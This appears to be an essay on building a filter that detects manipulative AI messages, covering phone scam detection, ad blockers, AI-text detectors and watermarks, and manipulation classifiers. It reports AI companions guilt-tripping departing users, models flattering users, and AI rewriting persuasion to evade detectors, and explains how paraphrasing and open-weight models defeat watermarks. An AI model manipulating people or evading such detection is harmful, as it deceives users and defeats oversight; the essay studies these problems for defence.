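Google's Scam Detection is a feature for phone calls that the user has to turn on. When a suspicious call comes from someone who is not a contact, an AI model on the phone analyses the conversation as it happens. The phone beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards so the other person knows the feature is on. If a scam seems likely, the phone shows a warning, makes a sound and vibrates, and the user can tap "End call" or "Not a scam". Google's *Use Scam Detection* states that the phone neither stores the audio nor sends it anywhere, and that the feature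 is "not 100% accurate". *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the feature was available on eligible Pixel phones in 15 markets and on some Samsung phones in four countries.

Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* reports that Android protects users from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total includes everything Android blocked or warned about, from ordinary spam to serious fraud, and presumably some false positives. The post also describes an IT professional who took a call that seemed to come from his bank, from someone who knew his name and address. A warning made him hang up and check his banking app, which showed no fraudulent charge. Google chose the anecdote, but it shows how an uncertain warning can help when the user has a quick way to check.

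Newer phones in some countries use a Gemini model to check text messages for slower forms of deception. One is romance baiting, in which a scammer builds a long relationship with someone before luring them into a fake investment. Google says such scams rely on gradual manipulation and lack the typical warning signs. A cognitive firewall would have to detect something very similar in a chatbot conversation.

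The feature for calls never runs on calls with the user's contacts. This exemption makes sense for privacy and for reducing false positives, but it leaves a gap when the user trusts a scammer. Someone who believes they are in a relationship will probably save the other person's number, and would then lose the protection well before the scammer asks for money.

Phones also have limited computing power. An optional mode called Enhanced protection uses larger Gemini models in Google's cloud to assess conversations with unknown senders. Li (2026), in *Google Messages rolling out Enhanced Protection mode against spam and scams*, reported it as rolling out in October 2026. Google says it cannot read this data, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*. Users of the cloud version have to trust Google's security design, while the on-device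 version doesn't require that trust because it keeps the data on the phone.

#### App boundaries

Phone operating systems keep apps separate, so an outside company's filter normally cannot read what appears in WhatsApp or a chatbot app. Google can do this because it makes Android and a widely used keyboard. *Google's September Pixel Drop Brings Scam Alerts to Canada* (Blake, 2026) reports that Pixel phones in some countries can mark a chat notification as "Likely scam" before the user opens the message. In the US, Google's keyboard can also warn the user while they write a reply, according to Ubergizmo's *Your Pixel Phone Can Warn You About Likely Chat Scams* (2026).

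An outside developer could ask users for Android's accessibility permission, which lets an app read the screen to help people with disabilities. Scammers ask for it too, and Sharma reports that Android stops users from granting it during a call with an unknown number. It also stops them from switching off its malware protection and, under a change announced in December 2026, from opening the developer settings.

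These rules block an action that scammers often need, without anyone having to judge whether the caller is manipulative, so they can work even after the victim has believed every word. They can't help when the harm is the belief itself, such as a false impression of a politician.

#### Calls that the phone answers or ends

Android can also check who is calling. Pogorelec describes a feature, developed with several banks, in which the phone uses the bank's app to verify that the bank placed the call. If it did not, the phone hangs up and notifies the user. Google ends these calls automatically but only warns about suspicious conversations, probably because a check with the bank is nearly certain, unlike the AI model's guess about a conversation. A related feature that looks for callers impersonating the user's contacts flagged more than one million suspected fake calls between June and December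 2026.

Call Screen, another Google feature, answers unknown calls for the user and asks who is calling. From the Pixel 11 onwards, in the US, an AI model on the phone can ask follow-up questions when the caller is vague, while the user reads a live transcript and decides whether to pick up. This makes it much like a firewall's proxy. It is mostly the caller who has to wait. Call Screen should work well against recorded messages, but an AI caller can answer follow-up questions and needs only a plausible reason for the call.

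#### Who gains from a device filter

Google has good reasons to stop phone scams, because scam callers are not its customers and scam protection helps to sell phones. Lee and Farafonova (2026), in *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android*, advertise an evaluation that ranked Android's built-in protection highest. The incentives would be much worse if the filter covered chatbots and feeds, because Google also makes Gemini and owns YouTube. If Gemini gave a manipulative reply, Google would have to warn the phone's owner about its own product.

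On a computer, the user could install a third-party filter. *Multi-Agent Firewall Architecture for Privacy Protection of Sensitive Data* (García Cuesta, Mateo Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián, 2026) describes one that uses a browser extension and a proxy to intercept all traffic between a user and a language model. Simple detectors and a language model then inspect it for private data that the user is about to send. The best version reached an F1 score of 94.93 percent, which combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of private data that the system caught. Private data is an easier target than manipulation in the reply, but a filter for replies could intercept traffic in the same way. It would face the same choice between a quick check that uses little computing power and a thorough one.

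### The precedent of ad blockers

A chatbot company might not want its users to install such a filter. Ad blockers are the closest precedent, because they have filtered websites for two decades against the owners' wishes.

An ad blocker is usually a browser extension. When a web page loads, the browser requests text, images and scripts from many addresses, and the extension cancels the requests that match a list of known advertising addresses. Volunteers maintain EasyList, the best-known of these lists. The extension can also hide parts of the page that contain ads.

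In August 2016 Facebook changed its desktop site so that ad blockers could not easily distinguish ads from ordinary posts. Users of Adblock Plus, a popular blocker, found a way around the change within days, and Facebook then altered its code again. Google, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, had more power over blockers because it also makes Chrome, the most widely used browser. In 2024 and 2025 it phased out the older type of Chrome extension, citing security and privacy, and this disabled the full version of the blocker uBlock Origin. A less powerful version still works in Chrome, and the full one works in Firefox.

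The makers of blockers can also have conflicts of interest. The company behind Adblock Plus lets ads through by default if they meet its standards for unobtrusive ads, and charges large advertisers for this. The maker of a cognitive firewall could easily end up doing something similar, with AI companies paying to have their messages treated as acceptable.

Ad blockers have an easier job than a filter for chatbot messages would. Many ads come from separate servers, so a list of addresses is enough to catch them. When a chatbot recommends a product, the recommendation comes from the same address as the rest of the answer, so only a filter that understands the text could find it. Browser extensions also can't reach into phone apps, where many people use chatbots. Still, ad blockers have survived, which suggests that a service cannot easily stop a user-side filter that people want and volunteers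 keep repairing.

### With a third party the user chooses

In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed that independent companies should supply the software that ranks and labels posts on large platforms. They called this software middleware because it would sit between the platform and the user. Each user could choose a filter from, for example, a newspaper, a church or a consumer group. They wanted to weaken the platforms' control over public debate without giving that control to a government.

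The social network Bluesky has a working version of such a filter. Since 2024, anyone has been able to run a service that labels posts and accounts, and users who subscribe can hide the labelled posts, see a warning or ignore the label. This is fairly easy because Bluesky posts are public, so a labelling service can read them all without special permission.

Private conversations are harder to filter. Daphne Keller, a lawyer at Stanford who is sympathetic to middleware, warned in 2021 that a filter might need data about a user's friends, who never agreed to share it. She also asked how middleware companies would make money, given the cost of reviewing content. AI has probably reduced that cost greatly since then, but it hasn't solved the privacy problem. Someone who let a middleware company read their chatbot conversations would give it some of the most personal text they ever write, often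 including details about their family and colleagues.

A remote filter would also add delay, because it would have to receive and read each reply before returning a verdict. The company could avoid much of this delay by supplying a model that runs on the user's device, but it could then no longer compare users unless some volunteered their data.

The best argument for having a third party run the filter is that it could follow one person's messages across email, feeds and several chatbots, and compare chatbots from rival companies. If thousands of subscribers shared their conversations, the third party could look for hidden goals in the chatbots and publish what it found, which a chatbot's own developer might prefer not to do.

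A chatbot company has little reason to give outsiders this access, so middleware may depend on a law that requires it. Schroeder and colleagues support media systems that work together and put users' interests ahead of engagement, but they warn that badly designed mandates could let governments punish particular platforms or could accidentally stifle decentralised alternatives. Without such a law, users could still install an independent filter in their own browser, but it would face the same difficulties as ad blockers.

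## Telling AI messages from human ones

A filter that screens only AI messages has to identify which messages an AI wrote. It could check for statistical traces in the text, a watermark added by the AI's developer, a signed record of how a file was made, or proof that the sender is a real person or a registered business. Each of these methods works in some situations, but a determined scammer can avoid most of them.

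### Statistical detection of AI text

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is and usually picking one of the more likely ones, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. A detector can run a passage through its own language model and measure how surprising the words are on average, a quantity called perplexity. Low perplexity suggests that an AI wrote the passage.

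*Style as a Confound* (2026), a study of false positives in academic writing by non-native English speakers, sorts 13 public detectors into three groups. Some compute simple statistics about how predictable each word is. "Zero-shot" detectors use the probabilities from one or more language models without training on labelled examples. Classifiers learn the difference from texts labelled as human or AI.

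In 2023 there were theoretical reasons to think that all of these would soon fail. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues at the University of Maryland proved a limit that applies to any detector:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two kinds of text differ, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. The worry was that TV would shrink towards zero as models learned to write like people.

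That hasn't happened so far, at least for long English texts. Later in 2023, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues pointed out that small differences add up, so TV grows with text length. Chatbots have also kept a recognisable style. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, mentions that AI models overuse the word "quietly". In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several detectors and found that the best commercial one, Pangram, made almost no errors of either kind on medium and long passages. The newsletter service Substack has since built Pangram's detector into its site, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

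Detectors do much worse in languages that their makers neglected. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh, including free ones that a school without a Kazakh tool might download. One of these flagged 81.4 percent of the human passages as AI-written. Its AUROC was 0.292, so it would have done better with its verdicts reversed. Zero-shot detectors calibrated on human-written Kazakh wrongly flagged only 0.6 to 1.4 percent of new human passages, but they missed much of the AI text.

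Non-native writers of English face a related problem, because people with a smaller vocabulary also write more predictably. The best-known figures come from a 2023 test of seven detectors by Liang and colleagues. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts that one detector flagged nearly 98 percent of the English-exam essays by Chinese students as AI-generated, while the detectors rarely flagged writing by native speakers. Those detectors are old, so the figure is a poor guide to the best current products. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, replied that its own tool showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts below its 300-word minimum. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes this exchange and cites anecdotal evidence of similar mistakes with autistic writers.

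The 300-word minimum is a serious obstacle for a cognitive firewall because most text messages, and many emails from strangers, are far shorter. A wrongly flagged sender would also find it hard to appeal, since an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, with no evidence that anyone could check. A plagiarism checker, by contrast, can show the copied passage.

### How a text watermark works

Developers can make detection easier by marking the text as the model writes it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), the software uses a secret rule and the preceding text to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list". The list looks random and changes with each token. The software then slightly raises the score of every green token, and the model picks a token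 as usual.

Where several words would do equally well, the model now picks a green one more often than chance. Where only one word fits, the nudge is too small to matter. A reader notices nothing, but anyone who has the secret rule can reconstruct each green list and count how many tokens were on it. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the test in compact form:

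$$z = \frac{g - \gamma m}{\sqrt{m\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens, $g$ is the number of green ones, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. The numerator is how many more green tokens there are than expected by chance, and the denominator is how much the green count typically varies by chance.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 65 percent. A 200-token text would then have about 130 green tokens instead of the expected 100, for a z-score of 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. A 20-token text would have about 13 green tokens instead of 10, for a z-score of only 1.3, and about 13 percent of unmarked texts would score at least that high by chance. A stronger watermark would be easier to detect in short texts, but it could distort the writing.

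Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. It doesn't change the model's word probabilities, only the source of the random numbers used to choose between similarly likely words. The test is similar. Someone with the key checks whether the word choices match it more closely than expected by chance. Anthropic reports no effect on the quality of Claude's writing.

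A big advantage of watermarks over statistical detectors is that the designer can choose the false positive rate in advance. That rate doesn't depend on how predictably a person writes, so someone who writes simple English without AI help is no more likely to be flagged than anyone else.

#### Where watermarks fail

The most obvious limit is message length. Kalina Bontcheva co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. She said the drafters discussed a threshold for very short texts with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). A typical scam text is much shorter. Factual passages are also hard to check, because they leave the model little choice of words.

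Paraphrasing weakens the mark too, since the replacement words are green only by chance. In the example above, a rewrite that removed half of the surplus would leave 57.5 percent green tokens, and the checker would need 800 tokens instead of 200 to be equally confident. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that even a slight remaining surplus is detectable given enough text. Newer methods try to detect the mark with less text. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) looks for stretches where the signal is still strong, since paraphrasing affects some parts of a text more than others.

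A filter that keeps a conversation's history could partly overcome the problem of short messages by analyzing all of a sender's messages together. This might work well against romance scams, which run for weeks, but it would do little against a single text about an undelivered parcel.

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposed a different remedy, in which the AI provider stores everything its model writes and searches this archive for text similar in meaning to the message being checked. Paraphrasing is less of a problem for this search, but the provider would have to keep a permanent record of its users' conversations.

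Open-weight models are probably the most important limit on watermarking. People who run one on their own computer control the software that picks the words, so nobody can make them apply a watermark. Watermarks therefore mostly identify text from models whose companies agreed to add them.

Even for those companies, a filter on someone's phone couldn't currently check most messages. Each company has its own secret key. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that nearly all current Claude models mark their text, but that the detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and some others. If every company eventually offered a public detector, a filter would still have to send a person's private messages to all of them.

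### Signed provenance data

Images, audio and video can carry a signed note in their metadata that records which tool made or processed the file. The note's cryptographic signature lets any compatible program check that nobody has altered it. The main standard is C2PA, and its notes are called Content Credentials. TikTok reads them, Claude attaches them to supported image files, and some camera makers and photo editors use the same standard.

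The signature makes a note hard to forge, but taking a screenshot, converting the file or saving it again can strip the metadata and the note with it, often by accident. A missing note is therefore almost no evidence of whether an AI made the file. The standard also doesn't cover text messages or live calls, because there is no file to carry the note.

Provenance data may be more useful for showing that something is genuine. If a news agency signed all its photographs, a filter could mark the signed ones as authentic and treat any unsigned photo attributed to the agency with suspicion. As with email authentication, this verifies the source but not its honesty.

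### Registering the sender

Sender registration can stop a stranger from posing as a bank, and it doesn't require analysing the message. However, it can't show whether an AI wrote the message.

#### Text messages in Singapore

Companies can send text messages that show a name instead of a phone number, and scammers used to put a bank's name there. Since 31 January 2023, organisations in Singapore have had to register any sender name they use. Phones show messages from unregistered names under the heading "Likely-SCAM". IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator, reports that SMS scam cases fell by 70 percent in the three months after registration became mandatory.

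The registry probably caused only part of the drop in SMS scams. Mobile World Live reports that these scams had already fallen 64 percent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, when registration was voluntary and just beginning. Phone companies also started scanning text messages for scams in 2022.

Scammers could also reach people through iMessage and Google Messages, which the registry doesn't cover, although their messages appear beside ordinary texts and look much the same. *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (MHA), reports more than 120 cases in which scammers used these services to impersonate registered senders such as the national postal company. In November 2025 the police ordered Apple and Google to block names that imitate government agencies or filter messages from accounts that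 use them.

Figures in the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) show that scam cases of all kinds rose by 68 percent between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, the period in which the registry became mandatory. Cases have fallen since 2024, but there were still more in the first half of 2026 (16,821) than in the first half of 2022 (13,576). Scammers first contacted 89 percent of the 2026 victims through online platforms. It seems likely that many scammers moved from text messages to other channels, though these totals can't prove it.

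The registry also has false positives. The government's ScamShield service warns that messages under the "Likely-SCAM" heading can be legitimate. IMDA planned to use the heading for about six months and then block all messages from unregistered names, but the heading was still in use in late 2025.

#### Phone calls in the United States

In the US system for calls, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature and one of three ratings. An A means the company knows the customer and has verified their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't verified their right to use the number. A C means it can vouch for neither, for example because the call came from abroad. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and can use the rating when deciding whether to block or label the call.

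More than 1,900 companies take part, according to STI-GA (2026), which governs the system. But the ratings are often wrong. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, collected industry evidence of this in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). By one count, 48 percent of illegal calls carried an A rating. Bankers' groups examined 12,900 calls that faked the numbers of large banks, shops and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

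Coverage is also patchy. TNS, which sells call-screening services, found that 85 percent of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5 percent between smaller ones. Americans received almost 4.9 billion robocalls in October 2024, 6.5 percent more than a year earlier, according to Telecompetitor. The system might have prevented some robocalls, but it clearly hasn't solved the problem.

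Singapore uses one official registry to vouch for senders. In the US, each phone company rates its own paying customers, and some companies have little reason to be strict. The FCC proposed tighter rules in May 2026, including a ban on selling better ratings. AI companies and platforms would face the same conflict of interest if a cognitive firewall relied on them to certify their own senders.

### Personhood credentials

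Registration suits businesses, but most people don't want to give their name to every website. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which would let someone prove they are a real person without revealing who they are.

A government office or another trusted issuer would check that an applicant exists and hasn't already received a credential, and then put one on their phone. When the person joined a dating site, the phone would produce a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid credential. The site would learn only that the credential is valid and whether it had already been used to join that site. Two sites couldn't work out that their accounts belonged to the same person, and the issuer couldn't see where anyone used the credential.

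Requiring a credential for each account would mainly limit how many accounts one operator could run. Running ten thousand fake accounts on a site would take ten thousand credentials, so the approach is promising against the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues describe. It is much weaker against a single fraudster, who is a real person and could get a credential. People could also sell or lend their credentials, or let an AI write everything they post. And websites might treat people as bots if they couldn't get a credential or didn't trust the issuer.

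### Labelling and disclosure laws in December 2026

Filtering would be easier if AI systems had to identify themselves, and several laws now require them to. The broadest is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) summarises the duties. Chatbots must tell users they are talking to an AI. Deepfakes need a label, and AI-generated content needs a machine-readable mark. AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

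An amending law postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). AI systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to start marking their output, and that grace period has ended. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

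A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply, and more than 180 organisations have signed it. Signatories commit to offering a way to check content for their marks, as *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes. This is the code's most useful commitment for a cognitive firewall.

China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content, including text, and hidden labels in file metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and tell users when a post is, or appears to be, AI-generated. This is close to requiring platforms to run the first stage of a cognitive firewall.

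In the United States, the laws vary by state. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but the act doesn't cover text. Lawmakers postponed its start from January to August 2026, and its requirements for large platforms begin in 2027. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users that they are not talking to a human. A California law on companion chatbots with a similar aim took effect in January 2026.

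These laws work best on companies that intend to obey them. A criminal who runs an open-weight model will ignore them, so a filter can't treat an unlabelled message as human. Honest senders may also be tempted to avoid the label. Uuk's newsletter cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know an AI made it.

### When people write with AI help

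People often write messages together with an AI. Someone may dictate rough notes and have a chatbot turn them into an email, or rewrite half of a chatbot's draft. Detection methods and labelling laws mostly assume that a message was written by one or the other, and detectors do badly on mixed text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* describes a test on stories and essays that people had written with an AI. Detectors performed poorly when the passages were short, the text switched often between the person's writing and the AI's, or a person had edited the AI's sentences.

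Watermarks treat mixed authorship consistently, but not always helpfully. Anthropic explains that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses. A text that Claude has proofread may have too few changes to detect, while a translation carries the full mark, even if every idea in it came from a person. The mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A detected mark is still good evidence that Claude was involved, so Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, is too harsh in concluding that a mark which covers both too much and too little is "a compliance artifact, not a provenance tool". But Claude's involvement is a poor reason to block a message.

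An engineer in Kazakhstan might write to a British customer and have Claude translate the letter. A filter that screened out AI text would stop it but pass a letter that a fraudster had typed by hand. The people most likely to need AI help with their English have also fared worst with statistical detectors, so such a filter could penalise them whether they used AI or not.

AI origin is more informative when it contradicts something the sender has said. If a stranger on a dating site claims to be a widowed surgeon and every message carries a chatbot's watermark, the user would probably want to know. Even then, the stranger might be a real surgeon with poor English, so a question or a label would be better than a block. When someone opens a chatbot themselves, they already know an AI is writing, so detection adds nothing and the filter has to judge what the chatbot is trying to do.

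## How a filter would classify persuasion

After a filter identifies a message as written by an AI, it still has to determine whether the message manipulates its reader. It could use the message's techniques, the intent behind it, or its effect on the reader. These criteria often give different results for the same message, and each requires different evidence.

### Technique, intent and effect

A filter that defines persuasion by technique flags any message that uses a listed tactic, such as flattery, false urgency or guilt-tripping. A filter that defines it by intent looks for a hidden goal. It would flag a chatbot that recommends a phone contract because its operator earns a commission, even if the recommendation was polite and accurate. A filter that defines persuasion by effect measures how far a message moves a particular reader from what they would conclude on reflection.

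In 2024 Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation specifically for generative AI. Rationally persuasive AI relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative AI exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information. These definitions describe how the influence works, so an AI system could manipulate people even if nobody had designed it to.

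Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum put more weight on concealment. In a 2019 article on online manipulation, they define manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. In their view, it wrongs people by undermining their autonomy, even if they lose no money. One objection is that some manipulation is open, since a person can recognise a guilt trip and still give in to it. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden, and that manipulators are careless about whether they give people good reasons. His account suits AI systems because a chatbot trained to maximise time in an app could be careless in this way without intending to deceive anyone.

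### The same health message, true and false

Suppose an AI system sends this text to someone with high blood pressure: "The medicines regulator has recalled your tablets because some packs contain the wrong drug, which can cause a stroke. Stop taking them and ring this number today." The message uses fear (a stroke), authority (the regulator) and urgency (today).

In the true version, the regulator has recalled the tablets and the number belongs to the patient's pharmacy. In the false version, there is no recall, and the number belongs to a company that wants to sell the patient a replacement. A classifier that reads only the words has to give both versions the same label, because the words are identical. It would probably also be confident in that label. In *Proactive Defense*, Volkova, Dupree and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 23 persuasion techniques and found that appeals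 to authority and fear were among the easiest to recognise.

Some lists avoid this problem by naming techniques that are deceptive by definition. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of how manipulative chatbots are, scores conversations for 15 strategies, including "false urgency" and "authority faking". These labels fit only the false version of the recall message, so a filter can't assign them until it has looked at the regulator's list of recalls. The result of that lookup largely determines whether the labels apply. Recognizing the technique mainly helps the filter choose which claims to check.

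Intent and effect can both separate the two versions without relying on the wording. They also come apart from each other in less tidy cases:

| Who sends the message | Technique | Intent | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy, about a real recall | Fear, authority, urgency | Open | Leads to the right decision |
| A seller that invented the recall | Fear, authority, urgency | Hidden goal | Leads to a dangerous decision |
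| A seller with an undisclosed commission, about a real recall | Fear, authority, urgency | Hidden goal | Leads to the right decision about the tablets |
| A chatbot that got the recall wrong by mistake | Fear, authority, urgency | No hidden goal | Leads to a dangerous decision |

A filter that blocked every message with a hidden goal would withhold a warning that might save the patient's life. If it checked for nothing else, it would also let the chatbot's mistake through. That mistake is arguably not manipulation, but the patient would still want protection from it.

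### How well classifiers recognise techniques

Researchers usually report a classifier's performance as an F1 score, which they calculate from precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the classifier finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a set of news articles contains 100 sentences that appeal to fear. A classifier flags 80 sentences and is right about 40 of them. Its precision is 50 percent and its recall is 40 percent. Its F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, is 0.44, or 44 on a scale of 0 to 100.

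*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that highlights persuasion techniques in online articles. The tool is part of a Chrome extension for journalists and fact-checkers that has more than 140,000 users. Its classifier covers 23 techniques and averages a macro-F1 of 23.7 and a micro-F1 of 41.8 across nine languages. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each technique with equal weight, while micro-F1 pools all the classifier's decisions, so common techniques dominate it. The lower macro-F1 suggests that the classifier does worst on rare techniques.

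The classifier's training data did not include three of the nine languages, and the research behind it was published in 2023 and 2024, so a newer model might do better. Even so, these scores are far too low for automatic blocking. They are more tolerable in a tool that highlights a sentence and lets a journalist decide.

#### Manipulative conversations

Datasets of manipulative conversations are closer to what a cognitive firewall would have to read. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts, each labeled by three people. It defined manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 non-manipulative dialogues, often because it mistook swearing and general nastiness for manipulation. Its macro-F1 for naming the technique used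 was just under 0.4.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, but later work found the same labels difficult. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) tested four prompting methods on four of the techniques, including evasion and feigned innocence, and got F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.16. Film dialogue may also be a poor guide to real speech. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduced 5,000 dialogues from web videos, which include the hesitations and interruptions of ordinary talk, but these are still conversations between people rather than with an AI.

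Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025), in *ChatbotManip*, had language models write conversations in which a chatbot pushes a simulated user towards some choice, and seven people labelled 553 of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 of 0.91 at deciding whether a conversation was manipulative at all. But most of the conversations were manipulative, so a classifier that labelled every conversation manipulative would have scored above 0.8. Gemini's average F1 across all the labels, including the seven specific tactics, was 0.62.

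Contro and colleagues define "fear enhancement" as drawing someone's attention to something they fear about not complying, and intensifying that fear to make them comply. A true recall notice arguably fits this definition. In their study, Gemini found 91 percent of the conversations that used this tactic, but only 48 percent of its fear flags were correct. They concluded that detection was not yet reliable enough for real-world oversight, partly because a monitor reading many conversations would probably raise too many false alarms.

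People also disagree about these labels, which limits how good a classifier can get. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance, the annotators' agreement was 0.61 on whether a conversation was manipulative, but only 0.38 on gaslighting and 0.23 on guilt-tripping.

Raters agree much more when the situation is narrow. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) looked only at how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Manipulative tactics included suggesting that the user was leaving too soon and hinting at something they would miss. Two raters agreed almost perfectly, with agreement scores of at least 0.91 for every app. The analysis left out the few replies they disagreed about. Among the rest, an average of 37.4 percent were manipulative in five of the apps, while a sixth, Flourish, produced none. Replies to a goodbye are easy to judge because the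 user has just said what they want, and the rater only has to decide whether the reply respects it. A filter could probably begin with a few situations like this one, such as cancelling a subscription or refusing an upgrade.

Replacing the raters with AI models may reintroduce some disagreement. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had people and language models label the sales tactics in product descriptions. The models generally agreed with one another less than the people did, particularly on subjective categories such as embellishment. The researchers therefore kept a label only if all the models agreed on it. A filter could use the same rule to reduce false positives, but would miss more manipulation.

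The wording of the prompt can also greatly affect scores. In tests by Volkova and colleagues, the F1 of one small model, Mistral 7B, on appeals to authority was 0.26 or 0.90 depending on whether the prompt asked for a confidence score. Several models scored below 0.20 on red herrings, which distract the reader with an irrelevant point. They may be hard to spot because they contain no telltale words, and detecting them requires knowing what the discussion was supposed to be about.

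#### Persuasion written by AI

All of these classifiers would face senders that can choose their style. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 texts in six languages. They took human-written persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' posts and r/ChangeMyView, and had four language models paraphrase them, intensify them or make their persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect". The models also wrote new persuasive texts from one-sentence summaries. Four language models then tried to tell persuasive texts from non-persuasive ones.

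Paraphrasing made almost no difference to the English results. Persuasion was easier to detect when the AI had intensified it (F1 rose by about 5 percent on average) or written freely from a summary (about 10 percent). When the AI had made it subtle, F1 fell by about 20 percent. The drop was largest for GPT-4.1 Mini, from 0.74 to 0.40 on the news texts. The subtle versions used "might" more often than the human originals and contained more plain statements. The pattern was the same in the other five languages.

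Half the texts were persuasive, so a classifier that called everything persuasive would score 0.67. On human-written posts from r/ChangeMyView, none of the four detectors did noticeably better. The detectors were small or old models by late 2026 standards, and stronger ones might do better on subtle text. But they would still flag every kind of persuasion, including honest arguments that a cognitive firewall should let through.

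The CogManip results also suggest that a filter should concentrate on subtle tactics. Yue and colleagues ran 13 language models through 1,000 scenarios each, with GPT-4o playing the user. In these 13,000 conversations, the AI judge never found a model flatly denying a fact or doubling down on a denial, so a filter that looked only for these crudest tactics on the list would have caught nothing. The judge often found flattery, and it also found models obscuring the issue or undermining the user's own view of a situation.

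### False statements and misleading ones

A technique label can't separate the true recall message from the false one, so a filter would also have to check what messages claim. The best evidence on how persuaders use falsehood comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026). In four experiments, people answered questions about science, probability and logic, then discussed some of them for up to five minutes with an adviser assigned to argue for a particular answer, often a wrong one. The adviser was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, or in one experiment sometimes another person.

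An AI model then labelled the 3,563 conversations. It found false statements in 51 percent of the AI advisers' conversations and 49 percent of the human advisers'. It found misleading statements, which are technically true but push the listener towards the wrong answer, in 37 percent of the AI advisers' conversations and 25 percent of the human advisers'. We can learn little about ordinary chatbots from these rates, because the researchers told the AI advisers to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. AI advisers that had to defend a correct answer made false statements in only 7 percent of conversations.

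Human advisers were less careful than the AI in the experiment that compared them. They made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations in which they defended a correct answer, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. One argued for a true claim by saying that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A false statement is therefore weak evidence that the conclusion is wrong or that the speaker means to deceive.

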